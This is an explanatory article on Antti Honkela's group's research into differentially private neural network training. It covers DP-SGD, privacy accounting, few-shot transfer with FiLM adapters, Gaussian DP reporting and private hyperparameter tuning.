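# Antti Honkela's studies of differentially private deep learning and few-shot transfer

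## What does differential privacy do to the training of a neural network?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person whose data it uses. To train a neural network under DP, a developer adds measured amounts of randomness during training, so that someone who studies the finished model cannot tell with confidence whether it was trained on a given photograph or patient record. The randomness makes the model less accurate, especially when there are few training examples. Antti Honkela's group at the University of Helsinki measures this loss of accuracy and looks for ways to reduce it.

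Honkela is a professor of data science who came to privacy from Bayesian statistics and computational biology. According to the University of Helsinki's *People* page, he coordinates the research programme on privacy-preserving and secure AI at the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), leads the work on privacy and infrastructures in ELSA, a European network for secure and safe AI, and advises the Finnish government on the privacy of health data. He was an associate professor when NVIDIA interviewed him for *Meet the Researcher*, and he also sat on the steering group of Findata, the Finnish authority that grants permits for the use of health and social data.

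Honkela did nearly all of this work with collaborators. Marlon Tobaben, a doctoral researcher in Helsinki, and Aliaksandra Shysheya of Cambridge jointly led the main study of learning from few examples, working with John Bronskill and Richard Turner of Cambridge and three researchers at Microsoft. Antti Koskela, a former postdoc in Honkela's group, led its work on privacy accounting. Joonas Jälkö and Ossi Räisä are regular co-authors.

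### The guarantee

Let M be a randomized training algorithm, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and E any set of possible trained models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The two datasets are interchangeable, so the bound applies in both directions. Ignoring δ, at ε = 1 no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000. The second number, δ, is an allowance for rare outcomes that break the bound, and researchers usually keep it below 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that the protection holds even against an adversary who knows the full algorithm and has unlimited computing power and any amount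 of outside knowledge.

In FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025), Honkela explained that DP makes it possible to prove that a trained model "can never reveal too much information about any individual" in the training data. The parameters ε and δ define how much is too much, and if ε is large, the proof may guarantee very little protection.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues, 2023) treats two datasets as neighbours when adding or removing one record turns the first into the second. A record can be a single image with its label (example level) or everything one person contributed (user level). The choice matters when people appear more than once. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri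 and colleagues (2026) recommend CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, as a test case. It holds 224,316 images of 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. An example-level guarantee covers only one X-ray, so a patient with several gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

### One step of DP-SGD

A neural network normally learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the error rises fastest) and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) described DP-SGD, the private variant that is now standard.

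1. Each of the N examples enters the batch independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the expected batch size. The actual size varies from step to step. This is Poisson sampling.
2. The program computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch, where ordinary SGD needs only their average.
3. It clips each gradient, replacing g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length (norm) of the gradient and C is the clipping bound.
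4. It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by L. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It moves the parameters against this noisy average, by a distance that the learning rate sets.

Suppose C = 1 and a batch has two examples whose gradients have norms 0.5 and 4. Clipping divides the first gradient by max(1, 0.5) = 1, which leaves it unchanged. It divides the second by max(1, 4) = 4, which reduces its norm to 1 but keeps its direction. The second gradient was eight times as large as the first before clipping, and is twice as large afterward. Removing either example now changes the sum by at most 1, and the privacy proof relies on this bound. Without clipping, one unusual example could change the sum by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

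### Adding up the privacy loss

A single step reveals little, but training takes hundreds or thousands of steps and the privacy losses accumulate. A privacy accountant is a program that takes σ, q and the number of steps and computes an (ε, δ) guarantee for the whole run. The guarantee is an upper bound on the privacy loss, so a crude accountant can make a well-protected model look poorly protected. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues report that the best general theorem then available gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their own accountant, which tracks more detail about the noise, gave ε ≈ 1.26.

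Koskela and Honkela worked on closing the remaining gap. The privacy loss for an outcome of a training step is the logarithm of the ratio of that outcome's probabilities under the two neighbouring datasets. Since the outcome is random, so is the loss, and the loss of a whole run is the sum of the losses of its steps. The distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions, which the fast Fourier transform can compute quickly. Earlier accountants of this kind gave tighter bounds than the common Rényi accountants, which track moments of the loss instead of its full distribution. Koskela and Honkela (2021), in *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT*, extended the method to runs with differing steps and bounded its numerical error.

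The group's few-shot study used a Rényi accountant, so its ε values, if anything, slightly overstate the privacy loss of the final training run. But Tobaben and colleagues also tuned the training settings on the private data and, like most researchers in the field, did not include the privacy loss from that search in ε.

The algorithm people run also often differs from the one they analyse. Standard privacy accounting assumes Poisson sampling, but many programs shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches, because batches of varying size are awkward for fast hardware. This mismatch goes back to Abadi and colleagues, who assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, proved that the guarantee under shuffling can be substantially weaker than the Poisson figure developers often report. This seems to support Honkela's remark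 in *Data Protection Day* that "implementing differential privacy securely is hard".

Properly implemented DP-SGD takes more computing time than ordinary training. In *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) used Poisson sampling throughout and found that ordinary training processed 2.6 to 8 times as many examples per second as Opacus, the most widely used DP-SGD library. Most of the delay came from computing per-example gradients. In one profile, the backward pass, which computes gradients, took 681 milliseconds, compared with 164 in ordinary training. They reduced the slowdown to a factor of about 1.2 by processing examples in fixed-size blocks and discarding the surplus gradients. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning named the work its best paper in March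 2026, according to FCAI's *Faster AI systems that are also privacy-preserving*.

### Why accuracy falls, and why pretraining helps

Clipping introduces bias because it shrinks the largest gradients the most, so the average of the clipped gradients can point in a different direction from the true average. Noise adds variance, making each update partly random. A smaller clipping bound C reduces the noise but increases the distortion from clipping, which makes C difficult to choose. The privacy budget also limits the length of training, since adding less noise per step requires fewer steps or fewer examples in each.

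Large networks can train well under DP, although many researchers expected them to suffer most because the total noise grows with the number of parameters. A noise vector with d coordinates has a length of about σC√d. With σ = C = 1, the noise on the 23.5 million parameters of a ResNet-50, a common image network, has a length near 4,850, while no single example contributes more than 1. But the noise is spread over all directions, and its standard deviation along any one of them is only σC. De and colleagues trained large networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 with no outside data. The previous best was 71.7%, but the same type of network reaches 95% or more without privacy.

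De and colleagues made their larger gains by pretraining the network. In this approach, a developer first trains the network in the ordinary way on data treated as public, then uses DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the private set. The first stage uses none of the privacy budget, and the pretrained network, or backbone, already turns images into useful features, so it has much less to learn during the noisy steps. After pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowered accuracy by 24.6 percentage points when the network was trained from scratch, but by only 2.0 after pretraining. With ImageNet itself as the private set, accuracy at ε = 8 rose from 32.4% without pretraining to 86.7% with it. Part of that increase came from using a bigger network, but the same network fine-tuned without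 privacy reached 88.5%, so DP lowered its accuracy by less than two points.

The method looks better in these figures because the "public" data resemble the "private" data: ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist mostly of everyday objects. Mokhtari and colleagues object that medical images, where privacy matters more, may have no such counterpart in public collections, so they propose chest X-rays and retinal scans as benchmarks. The developer also decides which data count as public, and the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning set, not the people whose pictures were used to pretrain the backbone.

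### Head, FiLM and All

Fine-tuning need not touch the whole network. Tobaben and colleagues split the model into the backbone and a final linear layer, the head, which turns the backbone's features into class probabilities. The head starts from zero and always learns. They then compared three choices for the rest:

- **Head**: the backbone stays frozen, and only the final layer learns.
- **FiLM**: the final layer learns, together with a small set of scale and shift parameters inside the backbone.
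- **All**: every parameter learns.

FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) replaces a, the activation of a channel in the backbone, with γa + β. The scalars γ and β are learned while the rest of the backbone stays fixed. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the activation is unchanged. A γ near zero suppresses a feature that is useless for the new task, and a large γ amplifies a feature. Tobaben and colleagues implemented this by unfreezing some of the scale and offset parameters already in the backbone's normalization layers, so they didn't need to add new layers. This gives 11,648 trainable parameters in a ResNet-50, under 0.05% of the backbone, and 38,400 in ViT-B, a transformer with 85.8 million parameters that was the study's other main backbone. These counts exclude the head's weights, which are also trained.

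Older theory suggested that All should do worst under DP because it exposes the most parameters to noise. Head avoids most of that noise but cannot adapt the features to images unlike those in pretraining. FiLM trains 10,000 to 40,000 parameters, in the hope that this many, if well placed, are enough to adapt the features.

### Is an (ε, δ) pair the right thing to report?

Results in this field nearly always come with one ε and one δ. DP-SGD satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, with a smaller δ for every larger ε. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with Honkela as last author, argues against reporting a single pair, on the grounds that it can badly misstate the protection.

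Their main example is the run by De and colleagues that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. If the attack wrongly flags 10% of the examples that were not, the full curve implies that it can correctly identify at most 61% of those that were. For the same model and the same rate of false flags, the pair ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone gives an upper bound of 99.95%, which is close to worthless.

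Comparing ε values can also mislead when δ differs. For the Gaussian mechanism, which adds Gaussian noise to a result, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This criticism applies to the group's own work. In the few-shot study, δ was 1 divided by the size of the dataset, so on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 10⁻³ with ten examples per class and 10⁻⁴ with a hundred. ε = 1 is therefore not quite the same guarantee at the two sizes, which Tobaben and colleagues list as a limitation.

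Gomez and colleagues propose reporting a single number μ, from Gaussian differential privacy (GDP). A training run satisfies μ-GDP if telling whether a record was used is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a normal distribution with variance 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. An attack with false positive rate α must then miss at least a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ) of the members, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A smaller μ means a stronger guarantee, whatever the dataset. For the CIFAR-10 run μ is 1.57, so an attack with α = 0.1 must miss at least 39% of members and can detect at most 61%, as before. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 0.5 corresponds roughly to ε = 2, μ = 1 to ε = 4 and μ = 2 to ε = 10.

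To find μ, one computes the exact trade-off curve between the attacker's two error rates with a numerical accountant, then takes the smallest μ whose curve never indicates more privacy than the exact one. Gomez and colleagues define regret as the distance the exact curve would have to shift, in both error rates, to indicate no more privacy than the reported curve. For the CIFAR-10 run, the regret is about 0.001 with μ and 0.217 with the single pair. When the regret is below 0.01, the reported μ overstates an attacker's best advantage over guessing by at most two percentage points.

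Gomez and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposal. Some algorithms have a privacy proof for only one (ε, δ) pair, which may not imply any finite μ. For DP-SGD, their rule of thumb is that the fit is good when σ is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. A short fine-tuning run can fall outside those conditions. In that case μ is still a valid bound, but the regret needs checking, which takes seconds on a laptop. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses how small μ should be. The group ran its fine-tuning experiments before the proposal and reported their guarantees in ε and δ.

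## How much more data does private fine-tuning need?

Ordinary fine-tuning can work well with only five or ten images per class. In their few-shot study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, Tobaben and colleagues found that a private model needs about 4 to 8 times as many images to reach the same accuracy at ε = 8, and about 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. A task that takes ten images per class without privacy would take 40 to 80 at ε = 8, and 200 to 350 at ε = 1.

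### The experiments

Tobaben and colleagues used two backbones, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a set of photographs that the study treats as public. They drew S images per class ("shots") from each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), using eight values of S from 1 to 500. They trained Head, FiLM and All at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and again without privacy. They also ran experiments on VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 datasets with 1,000 training images each, which range from pets and flowers to satellite pictures, tissue slides and computer-drawn shapes.

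For every combination, they held back 30% of the private images and ran 20 tuning trials, in which a search program used the results so far to choose the next settings. They then retrained on all the private images with the best settings and measured accuracy on the full test set. They ran each experiment three times. Their ε doesn't include the privacy loss from tuning. The largest CIFAR-100 configuration took more than 700 GPU hours.

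To compare datasets, they defined transfer difficulty (TD) from two accuracies measured without privacy:

TD = 100 × (Acc_All − Acc_Head) / Acc_All.

If the backbone's features already suit the new images, training the final layer alone works almost as well as training everything, and TD is near zero. In the study, values up to 5 count as low and values above 10 as high. On SVHN, All reached 91.6% and Head only 43.1%, which gives a TD of 52.9. TD is 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 7.8 for CIFAR-100.

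A task can have a low TD without being easy. The retina scans in VTAB-1k have a TD of 0.2 because neither Head nor All learned much from them. Most of the scans belong to one class, and the models predicted that class at every privacy level and were right about 74% of the time.

### From ten shots to hundreds

The table gives accuracy (%) for ViT-B with FiLM.

| Dataset (TD) | Shots | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
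|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1.0) | 10 | 23.8 | 71.5 | 95.3 |
| | 100 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| | 500 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (7.8) | 10 | 5.1 | 53.3 | 84.2 |
| | 100 | 71.6 | 88.1 | 91.6 |
| | 500 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| SVHN (52.9) | 10 | 11.1 | 14.4 | 31.0 |
| | 100 | 17.0 | 53.4 | 87.7 |
| | 500 | 43.7 | 83.7 | 93.6 |

On CIFAR-100, ten shots gave 84.2% accuracy without privacy and 5.1% at ε = 1. The private model needed about 250 shots to match the non-private result, reaching 84.9%.

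The published multipliers are averages of many such comparisons. Tobaben and colleagues took the median accuracy at each of the eight sizes and interpolated linearly between these medians to find the smallest number of shots at which the private model matched a non-private one trained on five or ten shots. They then averaged the results over both non-private shot counts, the three datasets and both backbones. At ε = 1, Head needed about 20 times as many shots as without privacy, and All about 35 times as many. The averages appear to include one degenerate case. With five SVHN shots, the non-private ViT-B trained with All performed at chance, so a private model could match it with a single shot.

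Surprisingly, the multipliers hardly vary with TD. They are around 30 at ε = 1 and 6 at ε = 8 for all three datasets. This is only partly reassuring, because the accuracy to match on SVHN is so low. With FiLM, ten shots gave 31.0% without privacy. By the same interpolation, a private model at ε = 1 needs a little over 300 shots to match that, and it still misclassifies most digits.

The multipliers also apply only to very small datasets. On CIFAR-100, the non-private model reached 91.6% accuracy with 100 shots, and the private model at ε = 8 matched it with 250, a multiplier of 2.5. Non-private accuracy had almost stopped rising by then, so the private model could catch up.

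The accuracy a developer can get from a fixed number of images depends heavily on transfer difficulty (TD). With 100 images per class, CIFAR-10 passed 90% accuracy at ε = 1 using 1,000 images, or 2% of its full training set. SVHN, with the same number of images, reached just over 20% even at ε = 2. Guessing gives 10% on SVHN, and fine-tuning all parameters without privacy gives 91.2%. The backbone has to change to recognize digits, and 1,000 images provide too little signal to change it when private training adds noise.

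### Why private models do not memorize

Without privacy, networks with enough trainable parameters classified nearly all their training images correctly, even when there were few, but their accuracy on new images could be far lower. At small ε, training and test accuracy were almost equal, and both were poor with few shots.

By definition, DP limits how much training on an image can raise the probability of classifying it correctly. That probability can be at most e^ε times what it would be if the model had been trained without the image, plus δ. For a model trained without it, the image is a test image, so test accuracy sets a limit on expected training accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 example with ten shots and ε = 1, test accuracy was 5.1%, so expected training accuracy could be no higher than about 14%. At ε = 8, the bound is too loose to rule out memorization. The gap between training and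 test accuracy widened as ε rose.

Clipping and noise hide most of what any one image contributes to training, so the model mainly learns patterns that many images share. Tobaben and colleagues describe this as learning under heavy regularization. More shots strengthen the shared patterns, so private accuracy keeps rising with S. Non-private few-shot models fit individual images so closely that an attacker can often tell which images they were trained on.

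### Which parameters should learn?

On VTAB-1k, training every parameter gave the best average accuracy without differential privacy but usually the worst with it. The table shows average accuracy (%) over the 19 datasets.

| What learns | ResNet-50, ε = 1 | ResNet-50, ε = 8 | ResNet-50, no privacy | ViT-B, ε = 1 | ViT-B, ε = 8 | ViT-B, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 27.6 | 48.1 | 58.9 | 29.4 | 50.8 | 59.9 |
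| FiLM | 27.9 | 49.2 | 66.7 | 28.8 | 53.6 | 68.9 |
| All | 20.8 | 36.4 | 71.7 | 26.1 | 51.8 | 71.3 |

The one exception is ViT-B at ε = 8, where All beat Head by a point.

All does best without privacy because many of these datasets need new features. Eight of them test properties like the number, position or angle of objects, which a network hardly needs to learn in order to name objects. On those eight, ResNet-50 averaged 62.0% with All and 37.3% with Head.

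Under DP, 1,000 images are usually too few to train the whole network (All). Tobaben and colleagues suggest that All needs more data than Head or FiLM to rise above chance, and their other experiments support this. With ResNet-50, ten CIFAR-10 shots and ε = 4, All stayed at 9.8%, no better than guessing, while FiLM reached 52.4%. With ViT-B and 500 shots at the same ε, both reached about 97.5%. The older theory that training more parameters reduces private accuracy looks wrong for large pretrained networks with enough data, though training all the parameters does hurt accuracy when data are scarce.

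Some of that penalty may come from poor tuning. With ViT-B and ten shots of CIFAR-100, the accuracy of All fell from 24.3% at ε = 4 to 18.8% at ε = 8, although weaker privacy should improve accuracy. All reached 36.2% at ε = 8 on the VTAB-1k version of CIFAR-100, which also has 1,000 training images. The accuracies of Head and FiLM each changed by no more than two points between the two experiments. Twenty trials may not have been enough to find good settings for All.

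FiLM and Head perform similarly on average. Head did better on several datasets at ε = 1, but FiLM overtook it as TD and ε increased. On the SVHN part of VTAB-1k, ViT-B at ε = 8 reached 52.4% accuracy with FiLM and 35.3% with Head. FiLM seems the safer choice for a developer who does not know how much the private images differ from the pretraining data.

### Images spread over many devices

In federated learning, private images stay on their owners' devices. A server sends the current model to a sample of users, each device trains it on its own images, and the server combines their updates. To protect each user's data as a whole, the training procedure clips every user's update and adds noise to the total.

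*FLAIR* (Song, Granqvist and Talwar, 2022) introduced a benchmark for this setting, with 429,078 photographs from 51,414 Flickr users, most of whom contributed ten or fewer. The model must detect which of 17 broad categories, such as plants, food or animals, appear in each photograph. The main score, macro average precision, measures how well the model ranks photographs that contain a category above those that don't, averaged over categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

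Song and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of a small pretrained network, ResNet-18, and scored 44.3% at ε = 2. Tobaben and colleagues raised this to 51.9% by training FiLM on a ResNet-18, which also cut the number of parameters in each exchange with a user from more than 11 million to about 17,000. One figure caption in their paper gives the previous best as 47.2%, but the results table lists that score for their own Head model. With ViT-B and Head they reached 59.0%, compared with 74.7% for the best model without privacy.

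The size of FiLM's advantage is uncertain. The score for All comes from the earlier paper, and each new score comes from a single run. In the new experiments, FiLM scored 4.7 points higher than Head on ResNet-18 but 1.8 points lower on ViT-B. Both groups trained with 200 users per round but added only as much noise as a round of 5,000 would need. The scores therefore estimate what a larger system could achieve at ε = 2, while the models actually trained have a weaker privacy guarantee.

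User-level privacy reduces accuracy much more when there are few users. In another federated test, Tobaben and colleagues divided 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images among 500 simulated users. The best private model, a ViT-B with Head, reached 50.8% accuracy at ε = 8. With the same number of images stored centrally and a guarantee covering only single images, ViT-B with FiLM reached 92.3% at the same ε. The training methods also differ, but much of the drop probably comes from having to hide each user's 100 images among the data of only 500 users.

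### The dispute over public pretraining

All of these results rely on a backbone trained on data that the privacy guarantee does not cover. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to how researchers test this method and to calling the resulting models private.

Tramèr and colleagues object that the "public" and "private" images in these tests overlap. Every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has learned to recognize cats and airplanes before private training begins. CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without using any of its training images, which amounts to ε = 0. High accuracy on such a benchmark may therefore show progress in pretraining and be little evidence of progress in private learning. Tramèr and colleagues contrast two possible worlds, "Transfermania", where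 public data represent sensitive tasks well enough for pretraining to help, and "Privacyland", where they do not and researchers need better ways to learn from private data itself.

Tramèr and colleagues also object that fine-tuning with DP doesn't protect the people whose data was used in pretraining, which would be true even if pretraining helped everywhere. People post things online for a particular purpose, or others post them without their knowledge, and a pretrained model can memorize what was posted. They give the example of Peter W., whose phone number the language model GPT-2 could reproduce because it had once appeared online. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages under strict DP, the model could still reveal his number, and he would have little reason to regard it as "privacy preserving". ImageNet itself contains pictures of children and nudity.

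In the few-shot study, Tobaben and colleagues cite the objection about benchmarks and respond by choosing datasets with a wide range of TD. One of them, Patch Camelyon, contains tissue images in two classes. Tramèr and colleagues had used it as a warning because a large web-trained model scored only 59.6% on it without fine-tuning. With 1,000 private images, ViT-B with Head reached 79.8% at ε = 1, compared with 83.8% without privacy. Pretraining can therefore help with some images that are rare on the web. Private fine-tuning can still do very badly when the backbone's features do not fit the data, as on SVHN. Most of the high-TD datasets contain digits, toys or computer-generated scenes, so they test distance from the pretraining data more than sensitive uses.

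The study assumes that ImageNet-21K is public, and no experiment with a backbone pretrained on it could settle whether web data should count as public.

Tobaben and colleagues list further limits. They did not train from scratch, try meta-learning (in which a model is trained on many small tasks), or test any adapter other than FiLM, and they kept the learning rate constant within each run. TD depends on the backbone and training settings as well as on the data. The guarantee varies with dataset size because δ does. At a common δ of 10⁻⁵, a nominal ε of 1 on CIFAR-100 becomes about 1.4 with ten shots and 1.1 with 250.

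### Where private fine-tuning stands now

In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, a later paper from Honkela's group, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call private fine-tuning of a pretrained backbone the state of the art for training large models on sensitive data. They reuse the FiLM set-up and find that the best training settings change with the task's difficulty.

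Improvements reported for one dataset often fail to carry over to others. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, re-ran 11 leading private training methods for images. All 11 gave results consistent with the original papers in the original settings, but only seven fully delivered their claimed gains on other datasets or networks. Random noise makes private training more variable, so a single lucky run can look like a new best result, which is a reason to treat the single-run FLAIR scores with caution.

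Mokhtari and colleagues tested private training on medical images in 2026. They used full datasets rather than a few examples per class, and compared pretrained networks with methods that use no public data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%.

Pretraining helped a great deal with EyePACS, the collection of retina scans from which VTAB-1k takes its retinopathy task. Its full training set has 35,126 images. At ε = 3, the best method without public data scored about 67%. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 79.2% with all its parameters fine-tuned and 68.7% with only the final layer fine-tuned. The task's TD was only 0.2 on VTAB-1k, but adapting the backbone mattered a lot with more data and a measure that does not reward guessing the most common class.

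On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, pretraining made little difference at the same ε. A small network using hand-designed image filters and no public data scored 82.2%, while a final layer trained on top of a very large CLIP model scored 82.0%. Pretrained networks scored higher only at larger ε. The two datasets appear to belong to different worlds in the terms of Tramèr and colleagues, so a developer with medical images cannot assume that a publicly pretrained backbone will help much.

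On EyePACS, the fully fine-tuned network reached 80.8% at ε = 8 and 83.6% without privacy, so DP lowered the result by 2.8 points. The best published non-private result is 95.1%. Mokhtari and colleagues did not test whether a network that strong would still outperform this one under DP.

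## How should the learning rate, clipping bound and batch size be set?

Rehn and colleagues found that the best clipping bound and batch size for private training depend on the privacy level, the backbone, the dataset and the computing budget. Values that work well under weak privacy can work badly under strong privacy. Developers usually find good values by trial and error, but each trial on private data uses up some of the privacy budget.

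### What a search costs in privacy

When a developer trains a model with several learning rates and keeps the best one, every run and the final choice depend on the private data. According to *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024), researchers often ignore the privacy loss from this tuning. The ε they report then covers only the final run, as it does in the few-shot study.

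The simplest way to bound the privacy loss of a hyperparameter search is to add up the ε of every run. If each run satisfies (ε, 0)-DP, then k runs together satisfy (kε, 0)-DP, so 20 runs at ε = 1 give ε = 20, which is almost no guarantee. Private selection methods give a much stronger guarantee by releasing only the best run and drawing the number of runs at random. Liu and Talwar showed that such a search can satisfy (3ε, 0)-DP. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) builds on this result with tighter accounting.

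If the number of runs, k, is fixed, the chance that every run scores badly is the single-run chance raised to the power k. A record that changes the single-run chance by a factor of e^ε can therefore change the k-run chance by a factor of e^(kε). If k is random, the chance is averaged over short and long searches, and one record changes that average much less.

Private selection still adds substantially to the privacy loss. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, found that the privacy parameter may double or even triple once it includes tuning. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, gives a version of private selection in which the privacy loss rises only with the logarithm of the number of runs. The general bound can't be improved much, because *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* contains an example whose true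 privacy loss almost reaches it.

### Adjusting the learning rate during training

The learning rate can also be set without a search. In *Learning Rate Adaptation for Federated and Differentially Private Learning* (2018, published at AISTATS in 2020), Koskela and Honkela proposed ADADP, a version of DP-SGD that adjusts its learning rate during a single run. They objected that Liu and Talwar's method uses two to three times the privacy budget and works only with random search.

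ADADP uses a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations. If a step is short enough, one full step and two half-steps end in nearly the same place, so a large gap between them means the learning rate η is too high.

1. Draw a batch and compute G₁, the noisy sum of its clipped gradients at the current parameters θ.
2. Take a full step to θ − ηG₁, and separately a half-step to θ − (η/2)G₁.
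3. Draw a second batch, compute its noisy sum G₂ at the half-step point, and take a second half-step to θ − (η/2)G₁ − (η/2)G₂.
4. Measure the distance err between the two end points, dividing the difference in each coordinate by the size of that parameter if it exceeds 1.
5. Update the learning rate: η_new = η · min(max(tol/err, 0.9), 1.1).

The tolerance tol is the largest gap the developer will accept, and the learning rate changes by at most 10% per iteration. The update relies only on gradients that already contain noise, so it uses no extra privacy budget. But G₁ and G₂ each use as much of the budget as a DP-SGD step, so ADADP can run only half as many iterations for the same guarantee.

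In a large network, noise accounts for most of the gap. The difference between two independent noise vectors has a length of about σC√(2d), where d is the number of parameters. The gap is half of that times η, or ησC√(d/2). The learning rate settles where the gap equals tol:

η ≈ √2 · tol / (σC√d).

For a network with d = 334,336, σ = 2, C = 1 and tol = 1, this gives η ≈ 1.414 / (2 × 578) ≈ 0.0012. ADADP applies this rate to the sum of the gradients in a batch, so with batches of 200 the equivalent rate for their average is about 0.24.

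Nothing in the formula depends on the private data, so when it holds, a developer could compute the learning rate in advance and avoid the privacy loss from the second gradient. However, the formula assumes that √d is much larger than the batch size, and here √d is 578, only about three times the batch size of 200.

Koskela and Honkela used this network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. They compared ADADP with a private version of Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each parameter, and gave Adam the best initial learning rate from a grid at each noise level. ADADP performed about as well as the tuned Adam and better than Adam with the second-best rate. On CIFAR-10, where they trained only the last layers privately, ADADP again matched the tuned Adam and had a clearer lead over Adam with the second-best rate. The comparison favours Adam because its ε didn't include the privacy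 loss from the grid search.

They also tuned ordinary DP-SGD at σ = 2 and reused its learning rate at σ = 4, 6 and 8, where ADADP was more accurate. The formula suggests this is because the learning rate should be inversely proportional to σ, so a rate that suits σ = 2 is four times too high at σ = 8.

With ADADP, the user still has to choose the clipping bound, the batch size and the parameter tol. Koskela and Honkela set tol so that the noise accumulated in each weight, about tol·√(2T/d) after T iterations, would stay around 1 or below. In the comparison with Adam, they also stopped adapting the learning rate halfway through the 100 epochs (passes over the data) and lowered it on a fixed schedule, to a sixth of its value by the end.

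### Why stronger privacy can favour a larger clipping bound

Rehn and colleagues studied those two settings in an ICLR 2026 paper. They fine-tuned ViT-Base and the much smaller ViT-Tiny (about 5 million parameters), mostly using FiLM and private Adam. Their main image datasets were SUN397 (87,002 photographs of 397 kinds of scene), CIFAR-100, a tenth of CIFAR-100, and Cassava (about 6,000 images for diagnosing plant disease). For ViT-Tiny on SUN397, the grid covered 640 combinations of eight learning rates, eight clipping bounds from 0.1 to 42, and ten batch sizes from 256 to the full dataset. Such a grid shows how accuracy depends on the settings, but a developer could not repeat it on sensitive data without a large loss of privacy.

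In the experiments, the best clipping bound C for ViT-Tiny on SUN397 was larger under strong privacy. At ε = 0.25, ViT-Tiny also needed a larger C than the more capable ViT-Base. Existing theory suggested using a smaller C for stronger privacy, because the noise has standard deviation σC and a smaller C should compensate for the larger σ that stronger privacy needs.

To explain this, Rehn and colleagues derived the C that brings the noisy, clipped gradient sum closest to the true sum for a given batch. The expected squared error is

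MSE(C) = C²σ²d + ‖Σ (1 − C/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ‖²,

where the sum covers the gradients longer than C. The first term comes from noise and the second from clipping. Unless the best C happens to equal the norm of one of the gradients, it satisfies

C* = (U · G) / (U · U + σ²d),

where G is the sum of the gradients that exceed C*, before clipping, and U is the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1.

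Suppose 1,000 gradients exceed C, all with norm 4 and pointing in the same direction, and the other gradients are negligible. With d = 250,000 and σ = 2, both U · U and σ²d are one million, so C* = 2. Doubling σ lowers C* to 0.8, in line with the older theory. But if the norms also grow from 4 to 12, C* rises to 2.4.

In the experiments, the distribution of gradient norms for ViT-Tiny on SUN397 shifted upward as ε fell, whether C was 0.1, 1 or 42. With more noise, the model learns less, and the examples it still gets wrong produce large gradients. The theorem allows C* to rise or fall, so the explanation depends on this measured growth in the norms. The theorem also covers only one step at a time and requires the private gradients, so a developer cannot use it directly to calculate C.

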